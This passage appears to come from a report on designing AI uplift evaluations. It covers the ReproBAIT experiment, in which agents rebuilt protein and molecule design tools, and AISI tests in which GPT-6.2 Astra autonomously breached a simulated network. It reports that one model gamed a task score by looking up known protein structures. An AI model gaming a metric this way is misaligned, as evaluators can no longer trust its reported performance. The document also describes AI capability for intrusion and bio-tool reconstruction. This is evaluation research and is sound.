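A recent experiment gives some evidence of how hard it is to keep knowledge from a model. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and the UK government's AI Security Institute, limited what AI agents could read and measured what they could still build. Some developers of biological software publish only part of their methods, to protect sales or prevent misuse. Withholding the rest may fail if agents can rebuild the software from what is public (AI Security Institute, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026).

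Four models tried to recreate selected functions of three tools, two for designing proteins and one for designing drug-like molecules. In each attempt, the agent received either the whole paper describing the tool or only its abstract. All agents had the training data, no internet access and 12 hours on one graphics processor. Each model made three attempts per tool under each condition, for a total of 72. The score was the new tool's performance as a percentage of the original's on one chosen measure.

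For the older protein tool, ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with the abstract and 92.2% with the paper. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% from the abstract alone, while the original developers' training code reached 89% in the same 12 hours. Agents also matched the molecule tool under both conditions, but its scores were so close to the maximum that they are a weak test of whether the extra information in the paper helped. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3.

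The agents may have already learned the paper's contents in training, which could explain why withholding it had little effect. A second AI model read all the transcripts and found clear signs of recall in 7 attempts and possible signs in another 17. Of these 24 attempts, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call this moderate evidence and do not claim to know how much recall raised the scores. If recall mainly helped agents that had only the abstract, the experiment understated the paper's value, just as leakage can shrink the gap between restricted and unrestricted experts.

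Anyone who uses a model to simulate a person with limited knowledge faces the same difficulty. The researchers in *ReproBAIT* could at least withhold a document, but someone simulating a chemist would have to withhold a whole field that the model learned in training.

The experiment also shows why organisers should not rely on a single automatic score. On the task based on RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100%, but it had built a table of known protein structures and looked them up. The two best attempts by Claude Opus 5 reached about 60%, yet almost none of their proteins contained a *beta sheet*, a common structural element present in 98 of the original tool's 100 designs. A biologist could notice this even without being able to read code, but not a participant who saw only the score.

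*ReproBAIT* is in effect an AI-only arm with two information packs. No biologists without software skills took part, so it cannot show what they would achieve with an agent. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool, so all 72 cost roughly $1,500, compared with at least $468,000 in pay for the smallest human exercise in the table above.

### When the exercise is unnecessary

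An AI-only arm is so much cheaper that organisers should run it first. Its result often determines whether the rest is worth paying for.

If the AI system fails at the missing domain even when a specialist asks the questions, people without that specialty are unlikely to do better with it. Organisers can then postpone the exercise, though perhaps not for long, because AI systems can improve within months. In April 2026 an AI model completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network without human help.

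That second result is an example of the opposite case, where the AI system completes the missing domain by itself. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had undergone a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

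GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this network, so the 95% interval for its success rate there is about 74% to 100%. Paying for thousands of hours of human work in a stripped-team exercise would add little to this evidence that AI can supply the skills for such an intrusion. The cost to an attacker is also small. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, at about $50.

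The test conditions favoured the models. The Institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Institute staff had also prepared the system and set the goal. People with no computing background might not manage that preparation. Organisers can check this in a day, rather than seven weeks, by asking a few of them to start an agent on a harmless task.

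The remaining question is whether people can use the AI's output in their own field. A group gains little from access to a network if it does not understand what it has reached, or from a working program if its chemists cannot work out which mixture to try. A *hand-over test* covers only this step. On the colour bench, organisers would give 13 cells of chemists a program written by AI and another 13 a program written by a programmer, without saying which was which. All the programs would have to run, but some would contain a harmless fault that a chemist could notice in the readings. Each cell would have eight hours to produce the target colour.

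This takes 26 × 24 = 624 participant hours, a fifteenth of the basic exercise. If both groups do equally well within a margin set beforehand, the AI's program is a good substitute for the programmer's on that task. If cells with the AI's program do worse, their logs should help evaluators tell whether the program was faulty or the chemists could not work out how to use it.

The full exercise is most useful between these extremes, when the AI system sometimes succeeds alone and its success might depend on who is using it. Organisers should still run the pilot suggested earlier to check that the task needs the missing specialty. With three full and three stripped cells, all without AI, the pilot takes 1,440 hours and can reliably detect a gap of about two points.

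The result must also be able to change a decision. A developer that will keep strict safeguards whatever the teams achieve has little reason to measure uplift with the safeguards off. If an exercise costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of changing the developer's decision, the change must be worth at least $10 million to justify the expense. A better decision about a model that might help cause mass casualties could easily be worth that much, but the result must arrive before the developer has to decide.
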